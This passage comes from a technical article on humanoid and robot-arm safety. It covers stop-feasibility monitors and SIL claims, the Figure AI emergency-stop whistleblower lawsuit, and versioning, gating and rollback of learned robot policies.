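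The estimated risk was low while the robot walked and peaked while it picked up and put down the object. In a typical failed stop in this task, the legs stood still but the upper body hit something. The fallback controller moves the arms to their final posture without using information about the surroundings, so the robot is likely to hit the conveyor when its hands are close to it. The results are better evidence about this kind of collision than about falls.

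Falls became a bigger problem when the researchers increased the floor's friction. The monitor detected only 74.7% of unstoppable states, compared with 88.8% under the default settings. Changes to joint damping and motor gains made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues explain that the feet normally slip a little and absorb some of the motion, but on a grippier floor, hard braking tips the robot over the edges of its feet. The share of unstoppable states also rose, from 30.5% to 36.8%. As a result, the states that the monitor wrongly passed as stoppable grew from about 3% of all states to about 9%. A rubber mat in front of a workbench might have a similar effect.

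### Why 99% accuracy does not satisfy SIL 2

Sun and colleagues also tried different thresholds in simulation:

| Threshold | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.05% | 99.38% |
| 0.49 | 78.56% | 98.44% |
| 0.51 | 88.32% | 96.46% |
| 0.53 | 93.58% | 94.05% |
| 0.55 | 96.82% | 89.14% |
| 0.57 | 98.86% | 81.52% |

In this table, a lower threshold is stricter, the reverse of the paper's definition, so the values appear to be limits on a risk score. The results are very sensitive to the threshold, and a shift of 0.1 raises the share of unstoppable states missed from 0.6% to 18.5%.

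Sun and colleagues conclude from the first row that a detection rate above 99% meets the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2. (The rate is 99.73% in their text but 99.38% in their table.) At this setting the monitor recognises only 62% of the states from which the robot could stop safely, and it would raise a false alarm in the other 38%.

The 99% figure probably comes from the SIL measure for rarely needed functions, which allows a SIL 2 function to fail in up to 1% of cases. But the G1 passes through risky states every time it picks something up, so the hourly measure applies instead.

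The hourly limit for SIL 2 is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures. Suppose every missed state counts as one. The robot could then enter an unstoppable state only

10⁻⁶ / 0.0062 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour

or about once in eight and a half months of continuous operation. Not every miss would do harm, since it matters only if a stop begins at that moment. But even if just one in a thousand did, the robot would be limited to one unstoppable state every six hours.

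A SIL grade also covers the whole safety function, including the sensors, the computer, the motors and, in this case, the fallback controller. Sun and colleagues measured only how well one neural network classified sampled states, using labels from a simulator that may be wrong about the floor. They calculated no failure rate for the hardware and gave no evidence that their development process keeps out design errors, which SIL also requires. By comparison, Doosan Robotics lists the protective stop on its arms as SIL 2 and gives a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

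The detection rate can't be converted into a SIL grade, but it is still useful. It resembles the behaviour success rate that Prather and Keller want alongside the hourly figures.

### An early stop and a button that works at any moment

Neither Digit's documentation nor the PRISM study gives all five parts of a contract for stopping a humanoid:

| | Digit, current stop | G1 in the PRISM study |
|---|---|---|
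| Trigger | button, pendant, safety PLC or lost communication | button, or the monitor once someone connects it |
| Deadline | not stated | *T*max, with no value given |
| End state | at rest, then power off | standing under power, arms raised beside the body |
| Restart authority | not stated | not covered |
| Record | not stated | not covered |

The trigger for the stop is the most contentious part. Sun and colleagues want the monitor to trigger a stop automatically before the robot enters a state from which it can no longer stop. They leave connecting the monitor to the robot's control for future work, so it did not command any stops in the experiments.

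On this task, an early stop would prevent the robot from working. About 29% of the evenly spaced states in the 54 simulated runs were unstoppable, and the estimated risk peaks when the robot handles the object. A perfect monitor would halt the G1 before it reached the conveyor. The monitor from the real-robot test would halt it even more readily, raising an alarm in about 52% of all states if 35% of them are unstoppable, as in its training data.

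If a person presses the emergency stop button at a random moment, the simulator predicts that the stop will fail in 29% of cases. A fallback controller that fails this often is hard to reconcile with the rule that an emergency stop must be available at all times.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that the monitor could discourage a premature start of the fallback controller. This makes sense when another program requests the stop and the stop can wait half a second. Applying the same rule to the emergency stop button would be dangerous. Suppose the robot has pinned a technician's hand between the housing and the conveyor. The monitor might predict that a stop would fail because a forearm would bump into the cart, and the robot would keep pressing on the hand until that prediction changed. The simulator's labels treat a bumped cart and a fall onto a person as equally unsafe, so the monitor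 can't judge which outcome is worse, though the person at the button often can.

The monitor could safely influence how the robot stops, provided that it never decides whether the robot stops. When someone presses the button near the conveyor, the robot could hold its arms still and balance using only its legs, or withdraw its hands before raising them. Since the legs usually stood still in the failed stops, the first option might avoid many of the collisions, although it wouldn't free a trapped hand. For future work, Sun and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a recovery policy first returns the robot to a state from which it can stop. Any such motion has to start immediately and needs a time limit, because the person at the button may not be able to wait.

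Engineers can also use the simulated stops before the robot goes into service. A map of the states in which the button fails would show them where to change the fallback controller, move the conveyor or choose a different approach path. They could repeat the simulation after each change until few such states remained, then test the worst of those on a real robot hanging from a safety frame. This would make the button more dependable without giving a neural network control over it.

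## The Figure AI lawsuit over emergency-stop certification

Engineers need time and money from their company to test a humanoid's emergency stop thoroughly. Figure AI, a Californian company whose humanoids run on its own VLA, allegedly began such testing and then dropped it. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

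A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court", according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. The complaint gives Gruendel's account, which he did not have to prove before filing.

### What the complaint alleges about the emergency stop

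Gruendel officially started in October 2024. The complaint alleges that in his first week he found that Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg approved Gruendel's proposed safety roadmap, but allegedly told him they disliked written product requirements.

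Gruendel pushed for an emergency stop button in the workplace because staff worked close to the robots. According to Gizmodo's summary of the complaint, the company seemed to cooperate, then more or less abandoned the effort. The French law firm DDG describes the dispute as one about certification. Its *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) says that Gruendel recommended in writing that Figure maintain a certified emergency stop, and later warned its leaders about the end of the certification work. Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) lists the emergency-stop certification among the safety features that Figure allegedly removed or downgraded.

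These summaries do not make clear whether the robots already had a working emergency-stop button whose certification Figure dropped, or whether staff had no dependable button at all. In the first case, people near the robots could press the button, but nobody could say how reliably it worked. None of the three accounts names the person who ended the certification work.

The complaint also alleges that Figure removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic". DDG adds that the company allegedly did this without approval from the people responsible for safety.

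### A punch that no emergency stop could have prevented

In July 2025 Gruendel ran impact tests on the Figure 02, the company's second humanoid. According to the complaint, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

The tests concern how badly the robot could hurt someone, not how likely it is to hit anyone. The press accounts don't report the force in newtons, which part of the robot struck the sensor, or whether the software limits of normal operation were active. An outside engineer would need these details to compare the result with the limits for robots that work beside people.

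The complaint describes one near miss in detail. A robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator while an employee was standing next to it, narrowly missing the employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. Mike Kalil mentions another allegation, that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.

None of the published accounts reports whether anyone pressed a stop button during the refrigerator incident, who could have reached one, or how long the robot kept moving. If Figure had no system for recording near misses, as Gruendel alleges, the people present may be the only source for those details.

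An emergency stop would hardly have helped against the first blow. A robot's fist moving at 3 metres per second, for example, reaches a head 60 centimetres away in 0.2 seconds. If a colleague needs one second to notice the malfunction and press the button, the robot receives the command 0.8 seconds after the impact. The button becomes useful if the robot keeps punching or pins someone against the refrigerator.

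A protective stop could have prevented the punch by halting the robot when the employee came near, but it needs sensors that reliably detect people, which the complaint alleges the robots lacked. A barrier or a greater distance would also have worked. After the impact tests, Gruendel allegedly told Edelberg that Figure needed to take "immediate action to distance personnel from the robots". Keeping people away was a better remedy for this danger than the emergency-stop button.

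### What it takes to certify an emergency stop

Certification means that an assessor confirms in writing that a specific design meets a specific standard. Certifying an emergency stop begins with a written description of the function. For a humanoid, the description might require the robot to sit down within three seconds of anyone pressing the button, then power off and stay off until someone releases the button and gives a separate start command. The description also sets the required performance level.

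Without written product requirements, the assessor has nothing to compare the robot with. The alleged dislike of them would therefore have been an obstacle to certification from the start, regardless of anyone's view of the emergency-stop button. The obstacle is bigger for a humanoid than for a robot arm because the safety standard for humanoids is still a draft.

Engineers then go through everything between the button and the motors and work out what happens if each part fails. For a wireless button, the analysis might include these faults:

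| Fault | Effect if nothing detects it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| a contact in the button sticks | pressing the button changes nothing | two contacts that the safety controller compares |
| the battery runs out or the radio link drops | the command never reaches the robot | a heartbeat whose absence starts the stop |
| the computer running the fallback controller freezes | the robot can't lower itself | a watchdog and a simpler descent on a second computer |
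| a motor drive ignores the command to switch off | the limb keeps pushing | a separate circuit that cuts the drive's power |

The remedies need analysis too, since stopping at a lost connection used to make Digit fall.

For parts that wear out with use, ISO 13849-1 has a simple estimate. If 10% of buttons have failed dangerously after *B* presses, and people press the button *n* times a year, the mean time to a dangerous failure is about

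*B* / (0.1 × *n*) years

With *B* at 100,000 and 50 presses a year, this comes to 20,000 years. The button is unlikely to be the weak part, so the analysis has to concentrate on the radio, the computers, the drives and the robot's ability to lower itself without falling.

Next come the tests. Engineers disconnect cables, freeze computers and press the button at awkward moments, such as in the middle of a step with a load in the robot's hands. For the electronics, one test of each fault may be enough, because the circuit should respond in the same way every time. A humanoid's balance varies, so those tests have to be repeated many times. If each stop succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 99%, the team needs

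0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* = 299 stops without a single failure. If the plan allows for one failure, it takes 473 stops. And the result holds only for the mix of situations in the test, so 299 stops from a quiet stand would reveal little about stops in mid-step.

Finally, the assessor checks the calculations, watches some of the tests and examines how the company develops its safety software. Companies hire an outside assessor largely because the assessor doesn't report to the manager who sets the delivery date. The certificate covers only the version the assessor examined. If the company changes a motor drive or the fallback controller, somebody has to decide which parts of the work to repeat.

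An uncertified emergency-stop button may work well, but people tend to judge it by trying it a few times. A stop that failed one time in seven would still pass 20 tries in a row almost 5% of the time. Casual tries also miss faults that stay hidden until a second part fails, and they rarely include the moments when a humanoid is hardest to stop. People beside the robot then don't know how much to trust the button, and may stand too close because it is there.

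A certified emergency stop would not have made the Figure 02 hit less hard or made its neural network more predictable.

### What a verdict would decide

Gruendel's case is about his dismissal. DDG lists three claims under California law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. Section 98.6 protects those who complain internally about working conditions. The third claim, wrongful termination in violation of public policy, covers employees dismissed for trying to uphold basic public interests such as workplace safety.

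Under section 98.6, dismissing someone within 90 days of a protected complaint is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts the presumption. Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, so the period reaches back to early June and includes the warnings he says he gave after the July tests. His most detailed written warnings allegedly came a few days before the dismissal.

An employer can answer such a presumption by citing "poor performance", if it has evidence. Gruendel will point to a favourable review on 29 July and a raise of $10,000 a year, five weeks before he lost his job. He also says that Figure gave him a different reason at the time, a "change in business direction". The two explanations don't necessarily conflict, since managers often choose neutral words when they dismiss someone, but Figure will have to explain the difference. The raise isn't conclusive either,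 because it came before most of the events of August, when his authority allegedly shrank, and Figure may have unpublished evidence about those weeks.

Figure could also cite a LinkedIn post from 30 June 2025 in which, according to Mike Kalil, Gruendel wrote that the company's "safety-forward approach to product development consistently prioritizes the highest risks". The post is weak evidence about the emergency stop, because it was about safety measures that included the robot's battery, and employees seldom criticise their employer in public. Still, it is somewhat at odds with the account that Figure neglected safety from his first week.

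Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, also reports Gruendel's concern in the complaint that Figure "gutted" a safety plan after the plan had helped win over investors and the funding round, which valued the company at $39 billion, had closed. Gruendel allegedly warned Figure's leaders that people could interpret the change as fraudulent, but none of the three claims in DDG's list is for fraud.

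Figure had not yet filed a response when Mike Kalil wrote about the suit. The accounts from the weeks after the filing contain no court findings on the refrigerator, the impact tests or the emergency stop.

A verdict might not settle those questions. Under section 1102.5, Gruendel must have reasonably believed that he was reporting a violation, so he could win even if the robots turned out to be safe enough. Even if its emergency stop was poor, Figure could win by proving that it would have dismissed him anyway. Gruendel seeks lost wages, damages, penalties and legal fees, none of which would require Figure to resume the certification.

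### Who may cancel a safety function

According to the complaint, several people at Figure could weaken safety measures. An engineer could remove a physical feature as a matter of taste, and Edelberg could downgrade the roadmap. A vice president allegedly told Gruendel that the company would ignore his safety requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it". Gruendel could object but apparently couldn't block any of these decisions, and the people he objected to were also responsible for getting the robot to market.

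A company needs some way to cancel safety work, because certification applies to one design and it can make sense to stop certifying a robot that is about to be replaced. Figure introduced its next humanoid, the Figure 03, in October 2025, a month after the dismissal. Figure has not publicly given the new model as its reason, and that reason would only partly justify stopping, because the people working beside the older robots would still have needed protection until those robots were removed.

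The decision to cancel should therefore leave a record that names the function, the danger it was meant to control, the robots and people still exposed, the measure that protects them in the meantime, and the person who accepts the remaining risk. The record takes perhaps an hour to write. An engineer who wants to remove a part because of its looks would have to find out what it does, and a chief engineer would have to accept responsibility for the consequences in writing.

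It is harder to decide how much power the head of safety should have in a disagreement with managers. If the head of safety can only advise, managers under pressure to deliver can ignore the advice, as Figure's managers allegedly did. With a full veto, a head of safety who is wrong or too cautious could hold up a product for months.

A narrower power would avoid most of this. The head of safety could order people away from the robots while the dispute lasts, but not stop development. Engineers could keep testing the robot behind a barrier, and someone outside the project, such as a board member, would decide within a few days whether staff may return. A mistaken objection would then cause some inconvenience, but if the cancellation was the mistake and people were still beside the robot, someone could suffer a fractured skull. The power would also have to cover demonstrations for investors,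 where the temptation to make an exception is greatest. According to Mike Kalil, Gruendel alleges that Figure's leaders blocked several of his proposals because they would have made the robot look less impressive to investors.

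## Versioning policy, skill and controller together

A certificate or a set of test runs applies to one version of a robot's software, which has many parts that engineers update at different times. Restoring last month's network weights may therefore not fix the arm that began pressing the gearbox housing into its fixture at a slant after an update, because the camera scaling, the controller's stiffness or the order of the skills may have changed since then.

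### What a release has to fix

To get the old behaviour back, engineers need a release tuple, a record of the versions of policy, skill, controller and configuration that they tested together and run together. For an arm with a learned policy it has at least eight parts:

| Part | What it fixes | What can happen if it comes from another release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | which trained network runs | the arm shows behaviour that nobody tested with the other parts |
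| Input scaling | how images and joint readings become the numbers the network expects | the network misjudges where the arm is |
| Action format | the order, sign, units and reference frame of the outputs | the arm moves the wrong way or too far |
| Control rate | the time between actions | the arm moves too fast or too slowly |
| Skill logic | which policy runs when, and from what starting pose | the policy starts in a situation missing from its training |
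| Controller settings | stiffness, damping and tolerances | the same targets produce more force on contact |
| Safety limits | permitted speed, force and distance | the arm stops too late, or stops constantly |
| Calibration | the positions of camera, joints and tool | the gripper closes beside the housing |

Calibration describes the physical robot, so engineers can't always restore the old file. If the camera has moved since the earlier release, they have to measure its position again. Restoring the complete old tuple can also loosen safety limits, for example by raising a force limit that the team lowered after an accident. The rollback should keep the stricter limit, and the team then has to test the old policy under it.

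### A fault that neither release had

Suppose release A has a policy trained at 10 Hz, or ten actions a second, and the robot plays its actions at the same rate. Release B has a new policy trained at 20 Hz and a playback rate to match. When B grasps badly, the technician restores A's weights but leaves the playback rate at 20 Hz.

If A's policy moves a joint by 0.05 radians per action, the joint's speed was

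0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 radians per second

and is now

0.05 / 0.05 = 1 radian per second.

Every joint passes through the same positions in half the time, so its speed doubles and its acceleration quadruples. A gripper that moved at 0.5 metres per second now moves at 1 metre per second. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the arm in the earlier scanner example, its stopping distance grows from 10 to 30 centimetres.

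The wrong rate also shortens every action chunk. At 20 Hz, the 20 committed actions in MoveIt Pro's example last half as long, so the longest acceptable round trip to the network falls from 0.95 to about 0.48 seconds. If the round trip takes 0.7 seconds, the arm may also start pausing between chunks. An engineer who sees the fast, halting motion will probably suspect the restored policy, even though its weights worked before.

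This mistake is easy to make in MoveIt Pro, because the default interval between actions is 0.05 seconds and a 10 Hz policy needs 0.1. According to PickNik, the software warns if the configured interval differs from the training interval the policy reports, but it still plays the actions at the configured interval. It rejects a chunk only if the faster motion exceeds a joint limit. An arm that normally uses a third of its permitted speed and a fifth of its permitted acceleration would stay within both limits at double speed. The software already refuses to start a policy if the general speed setting is below 100%, on the grounds that a policy should run at the speed of its training. Refusing to start when the intervals differ would also prevent a policy from running at the wrong speed.

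### When the controller misreads the policy's actions

A policy outputs a row of numbers, which the software below it must interpret correctly. *ActionShift* (Attri) tests what happens when the software misinterprets them while the policy and the task stay the same. The benchmark varies seven things: which number drives which axis, its sign, its scale, whether it is a position or a change of position, the reference frame, the delay, and whether the gripper command is inverted.

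Simulated arms picked up, pushed, pulled and stacked cubes. With the correct conventions, policies trained by trial and error succeeded in up to 100% of episodes. With altered conventions that the robot had no information about, they succeeded in at most 0.7%. The success rate of a Diffusion Policy trained by imitation fell from around 60% to 0.3%. The weights did not change, so this is direct evidence that a policy can fail even with correct weights. But the tests combine changes to several of the seven fields, so they don't show how much harm a single wrong sign would do.

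Such errors can arise when engineers write a program to convert recordings from one robot's format to another's, because they have to get every convention right by hand. A mistake produces no error message, and the arm moves to the wrong place without any visible sign of a fault.

Attri also tested ways to find the mismatch. In the most successful ones, the robot made a few small movements before the task, without using the gripper, and compared its response with the response expected under each possible set of conventions. When the robot was given a list of nine possible sets, six such movements restored success on the cube-picking task to 98.7%. A variant that stopped once the remaining uncertainty no longer affected the task did about as well with roughly three movements. When the robot was given only the fields that could vary, success reached 45.8%. A network designed to infer the conventions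 from ordinary motion never succeeded.

A team that keeps its old release tuples already has such a list. After a rollback, the team could move the arm slightly a few times to check that it responds as specified in the restored tuple.

The movements can't compensate for a delay. When actions took effect two to four steps late, even a robot that knew all the conventions succeeded in only 2.7% of picking episodes. A policy trained with varying delays reached 52.8%. The tuple should therefore record a policy's control rate and the delay it was trained for. Attri did not vary the control rate itself, so the benchmark gives no success rate for the 10 Hz example.

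### Seven stages from a new version to a possible rollback

A complete tuple tells engineers what to restore, but they also need a procedure for admitting new versions and for deciding when to go back. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose one for robots whose skills are separate modules, such as grasping, aligning and placing. A new version remains a candidate until it has passed the first four stages:

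1. Registration: the software enters the candidate in a registry with its inputs, outputs, permissions and dependencies, and keeps the old version.
2. Compatibility: four checks compare the candidate with the rest of the system.
3. Sandbox: the candidate performs test tasks in isolation, some with added noise, delays or missing tools.
4. Shadow mode: the candidate receives the same live inputs as the active version and computes its own actions, but only the active version moves the robot.
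5. Activation: the candidate replaces the active version if its results meet the thresholds for that workplace. Near people, a person may also have to approve it.
6. Monitoring: the software tracks success, rule warnings, anomalies and human interventions.
7. Rollback: if monitoring finds an unacceptable change, the software restores the old version and stores the full history.

The compatibility checks in stage 2 examine whether the existing software can still call the module (interface), whether the current rules cover everything it may do (permissions), how its timing, retries and anomalies compare with the old version's (behaviour), and whether the robot can still abort safely and return to the old version (recovery). A candidate with an interface mismatch is rejected immediately. One with weak recovery may run only under monitoring, with a rollback prepared.

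Qin and colleagues illustrate the need for the recovery check with a new grasping module that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. The module succeeds more often, and every grip stays below the force limit. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure depended on the skipped alignment check.

When a monitored figure for an active version crosses its threshold, the software restricts the version, refers the matter to a person, or rolls back. A withdrawn version may return to the sandbox or shadow mode, or continue in a less risky setting.

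In shadow mode, the robot's arm follows the active version, so the camera never shows the consequences of the candidate's choices. If the candidate would have dropped the housing, its next input still shows the housing in the gripper.

### How well the procedure worked in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested 42 candidates on a simulated arm, 24 of them with planted faults. The compatibility checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty candidates (75%) and none of the 18 harmless ones. But relaxing all the checks' thresholds by 10% halved the share of faulty candidates blocked to 37.5%, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%.

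They then compared three ways of handling updates, in 15 runs of six update rounds each:

| Result in the last round | Never update | Update immediately | Seven stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Rule violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety benefit is clear within this simulation, but the evidence that the procedure preserves most of the improvement is much weaker. Updating immediately gained 7.4 percentage points over never updating, while updating through the seven stages gained only 1.9, about a quarter as much. The runs varied so widely that even the gap between the two ways of updating could be due to chance (p = 0.094).

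A further experiment suggests why the gain was small. The procedure blocked every faulty candidate, but it also seems to have rejected more than half of the harmless ones. The reported false-accept rate was 54% under the loosest rules and 64% under the rules for workplaces shared with people. These appear to be rates of false rejection, because no faulty candidate was accepted, the percentages match 49 and 58 of the 90 harmless candidates (18 in each of five runs), and the accompanying explanation mentions rejected harmless versions.

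Despite its blind spot, shadow mode found 40% of the problems detected before activation, including all cases of unstable retrying, none of which the sandbox found.

To test rollback, Qin and colleagues introduced sensor noise, delays or changed object positions while a version was already active. Rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80% of 240 attempts. The rest failed even though the simulator can instantly return the arm to an earlier state, which no real arm can do. The researchers also calculated from the recorded runs that rollback would succeed in only 58% of attempts without the recovery check before release. A team should therefore rehearse the return to the old version before it activates the new one.

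### Which tests to repeat when one module changes

Restoring one old module creates a new combination if the other modules have since changed. Engineers could retest every task that uses the module, but that takes many runs. For ordinary code, tools select the tests affected by the changed files. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found that this doesn't work for retrained modules. A tool that compares training code selects no tests because the code is the same for both versions, while one that compares weight files selects every test because the weights always differ.

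One study divided a simulated two-armed peg-in-hole task into modules for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and trained four versions of each. One complete set of modules succeeded in 31% of episodes and another in 19%. The first set failed in all 100 episodes when its reaching module was replaced with the second set's. Combining modules from two releases that each work to some degree can therefore produce a system that doesn't work at all.

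The proposed shortcut is to run the new module alone for a whole episode and compare its success rate with the old module's. If the rates differ by at least 10 percentage points, engineers use that result to accept or reject the update. Otherwise, they test the complete task. Over 48 updates, this rule gave the right decision 39 times, compared with 36 for testing the complete task every time. The complete test did worse partly because it allowed drops of up to 5 points. The difference of three cases could easily be chance.

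Under the rule, only half of the updates needed the complete test, but the single-module test also takes 100 episodes for each new version. If *k* tasks use the module and half of them still need a complete test, the total is 100 + 50*k* episodes instead of 100*k*. The rule breaks even at two tasks, and with ten it takes 600 episodes instead of 1,000.

The single-module test also let through 9 of the 24 updates that made the task worse, which is too many for a robot that handles heavy parts near people. A team could still use it to decide what to test first, but it gives little information about modules that the robot may never get to use. In a door-opening task, a final module succeeded in 80% of episodes on its own, but the full sequence stayed at 0% because the earlier modules never brought the robot to the last step.

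### ICAN-DEPLOY and a fixed identity

Even thorough tests can miss a fault, so software companies often give a new version a small share of the work first, which they call a canary release. The usual tools identify software by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its files that changes with each version. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the robot's identity the same during updates, so that its certificate and logs keep referring to the same robot.

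The hash covers the robot's basic instructions, its rule files, a profile set by the operator, the version of the underlying software and the names of its skills, but not the skills' version numbers. A new version of "grasp" goes through validation and shadow mode, then runs provisionally for 30 seconds. If the monitored figures are acceptable, it becomes the active version in a single step. If they are not, or if the software reports an error, the robot goes back to the old version.

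In 100 trial releases on a simulated Franka arm, the hash never changed when it left out the version numbers, but every release produced three different hashes when Qin and colleagues included them.

The formal proof shows that none of the seven types of step in a release changes anything the hash is calculated from, so the hash stays the same after any sequence of steps. A program that explored all 38 reachable states of a small model confirmed this. But the proof doesn't cover behaviour, so a later version of "grasp" could push much harder under the same hash. The result also follows almost directly from the decision to leave version numbers out of the hash, so the 100 trials add little to the proof. Qin and colleagues concede that "three independent corroborations of a tautology are still a tautology", though they argue that the comparison with three hashes shows the property can fail.

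They nevertheless suggest that a robot certified once could receive any later version of its skills under the same certificate. That doesn't follow for a safety certificate, which is based on the behaviour the assessor examined. A fixed identity helps engineers link logs over a robot's lifetime, but they need a second hash, calculated from the whole release tuple, to know what was running.

The tests with software errors are more informative. When an error occurred during the provisional period, the system restored the old version in all 50 trials, but without the code that handles such errors, the new version stayed active in all 50.

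If the robot doesn't use the new skill during the 30-second trial period, as can happen on a quiet shift, the software promotes the skill anyway. Even the five grasps in each of the 100 trials are few, since a version that fails one grasp in ten would get through five without a failure 59% of the time. It would be better to require a minimum number of uses than a fixed time.

### What MoveIt Pro checks today

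MoveIt Pro's policy server reports which checkpoint (saved network) it has loaded, the exact revision, a hash of its configuration file, and whether a changed configuration is still waiting to load. PickNik tells users of a remote server to confirm before a run that the server is ready, that no configuration change is waiting to load, and that the revision is the intended one. If the checkpoint comes from a local folder, the revision is empty, so the team has to identify the version some other way. PickNik also warns that this check does not measure the quality of the actions.

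The revision and the hash cover only part of the release tuple. The interval between actions, the force thresholds and the tolerances are in a separate task file. The tool that installs a new checkpoint doesn't edit this file, so the engineer copies the interval and camera names into it by hand. An engineer who restores an old checkpoint can therefore leave the new interval in place, which is the 10 Hz fault. Swapped cameras or colour channels also produce no error.

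A team could close much of this gap by calculating one hash from the task file, the server configuration, the controller settings and the calibration, and storing it with the checkpoint revision. The robot would then start only if the combination were on a list of tested releases.

The return to an earlier version differs between the three systems:

| | Governed Capability Evolution | ICAN-DEPLOY | MoveIt Pro |
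|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a monitored figure crosses its threshold | a crossed threshold, a software error or an operator's request | an engineer selects an earlier checkpoint |
| Deadline | not stated | by the end of the 30-second trial | after the running policy stops |
| End state | old version active | old version active, same identity hash | old checkpoint loaded, task file unchanged |
| Restart authority | software, or a person where the rules require approval | not stated | whoever starts the next run |
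| Record | full history of each version | log of each release | revision and configuration hash |

### When to swap, and what stays as it was

If someone changes the server's configuration during a run, MoveIt Pro waits for the running policy to stop before it loads the new one. This keeps two policies from controlling the same movement, but the arm may still be holding the housing when the run ends, and the next policy could open the gripper with its first action.

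A swap should therefore wait until the arm is at rest, the gripper is empty and no old actions remain in the queue. If the faulty version is holding the housing, the operator should stop the arm and keep the load secured. A person or a simple tested program can then lower the housing onto a support before the swap. The restored policy also needs to start from its usual position. In PickNik's example, the robot opens its gripper and moves to a set pose before the policy begins, because the training runs started that way.

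Restoring the files doesn't undo what the robot did in the workshop. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that a robot can't take back a dropped object or a collision. The housing may still be wedged at a slant in the fixture, a position that may never have appeared in the old policy's training data. Somebody has to free the housing, check it and the fixture for damage, and put the next one on the pallet. If the arm hit something hard, the camera or gripper may have shifted, and the engineers have to recalibrate it before the old release can run as it did.

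## An experiment comparing a check before release with rollback after it

Catching a bad version before any robot runs it is better than rolling it back after an accident, but tests before release take time and can hold up good versions. The group that proposed the seven stages in *Governed Capability Evolution* measured both effects in a simulation study, posted in April 2026 and since revised. They deliberately damaged new versions of a robot's software and compared a promotion gate (a test that a new version must pass before it replaces the one in use) with rollback after release and with no protection.

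### The rules for the gate and the rollback

Two simulated arms had to bring a peg and a plate together and insert the peg into the plate's hole. Four neural networks took turns controlling the arms on a fixed schedule. The robot kept learning by trial and error, and each round of training produced a new version of the networks. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of 13, the researchers replaced the new version with one they had damaged by adding random noise to the weights. They did four runs for each way of handling updates, which gave 12 damaged versions for each way.

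Both rules use *R*, the average reward per episode. This score also counts partial progress, which helps because complete insertions were too rare to compare.

The gate tests the old and the new version on 30 fresh episodes each and releases the new one only if it loses no more than 10%:

*R*_new ≥ 0.9 × *R*_old

The rollback rule releases every version untested. It restores the previous version if the reward in use falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds:

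*R*_now < 0.85 × median(last three rounds)

If those rounds scored 300, 320 and 310, the median is 310 and the rollback triggers below 263.5.

### Twelve stopped, nine reversed

| | Gate | Rollback | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged versions stopped or reversed | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | none |
| The same, run by run | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 0 | none |
| Average loss of reward when a damaged version arrived | none | 17.6% | 14.5% |
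| Undamaged versions refused or reversed | 22.5% | none | none |
| Test episodes per new version | 60 | none | none |

Rollback did not reduce the initial loss, because it acts only after the damaged version has been in use. The difference between 17.6% and 14.5% is small compared with the variation between cases. Rollback also did not clearly shorten the recovery. Reward returned to normal after about one round with rollback, and did the same in 11 of 12 cases without protection, because the next round of training usually repaired the damage. Rollback would probably help more with a factory robot, which may not get another version for weeks.

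The gate's refusal rate of 22.5% is an average over four runs that differed widely. The gate accepted every undamaged version in two runs and refused 40% and 50% of them in the other two. Nobody knows how many of the refused versions were better than the ones they would have replaced, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse. Some refusals may have been bad luck, because the simulator drew new starting positions for every test and so did not test the old and new versions from the same ones.

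### Why the gate could hardly miss

The researchers chose the amount of noise so that a damaged version would lose well over the permitted 10%, and the 12 versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4% in the gate's tests. The perfect score therefore mostly confirms that the software applies its rule. The gate's mistakes would occur with losses closer to the limit, perhaps 8% or 12%, where luck in the 30 episodes can change the decision, but the experiment had no such cases.

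The researchers did test the rollback rule on milder damage. They took the final version from each run, added noise at several levels, and repeated each test three times:

| Noise (1 = the usual spread of the weights) | Average loss of reward, by run | Rollbacks triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 of 12 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | up to 12.7% | 0 of 48 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% to 21.7% | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5, as in the main experiment | 17.7% to 27.5% | 11 of 12 |

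The rule allows losses of up to 15%, which also explains why rollback missed all three damaged versions in one run. Their rewards were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4% below the median, because the same amount of noise did less harm to that run's networks.

Small losses can also add up, because both rules compare a version with its recent predecessors. Suppose every release is 7% worse than the one before. The gate accepts each of them, since 0.93 is above 0.9. The median of the last three rounds is the reward from two rounds earlier, so the rollback rule compares 0.93² = 0.865 with 0.85 and doesn't trigger either. After ten releases the reward is down to

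0.93¹⁰ = 0.48

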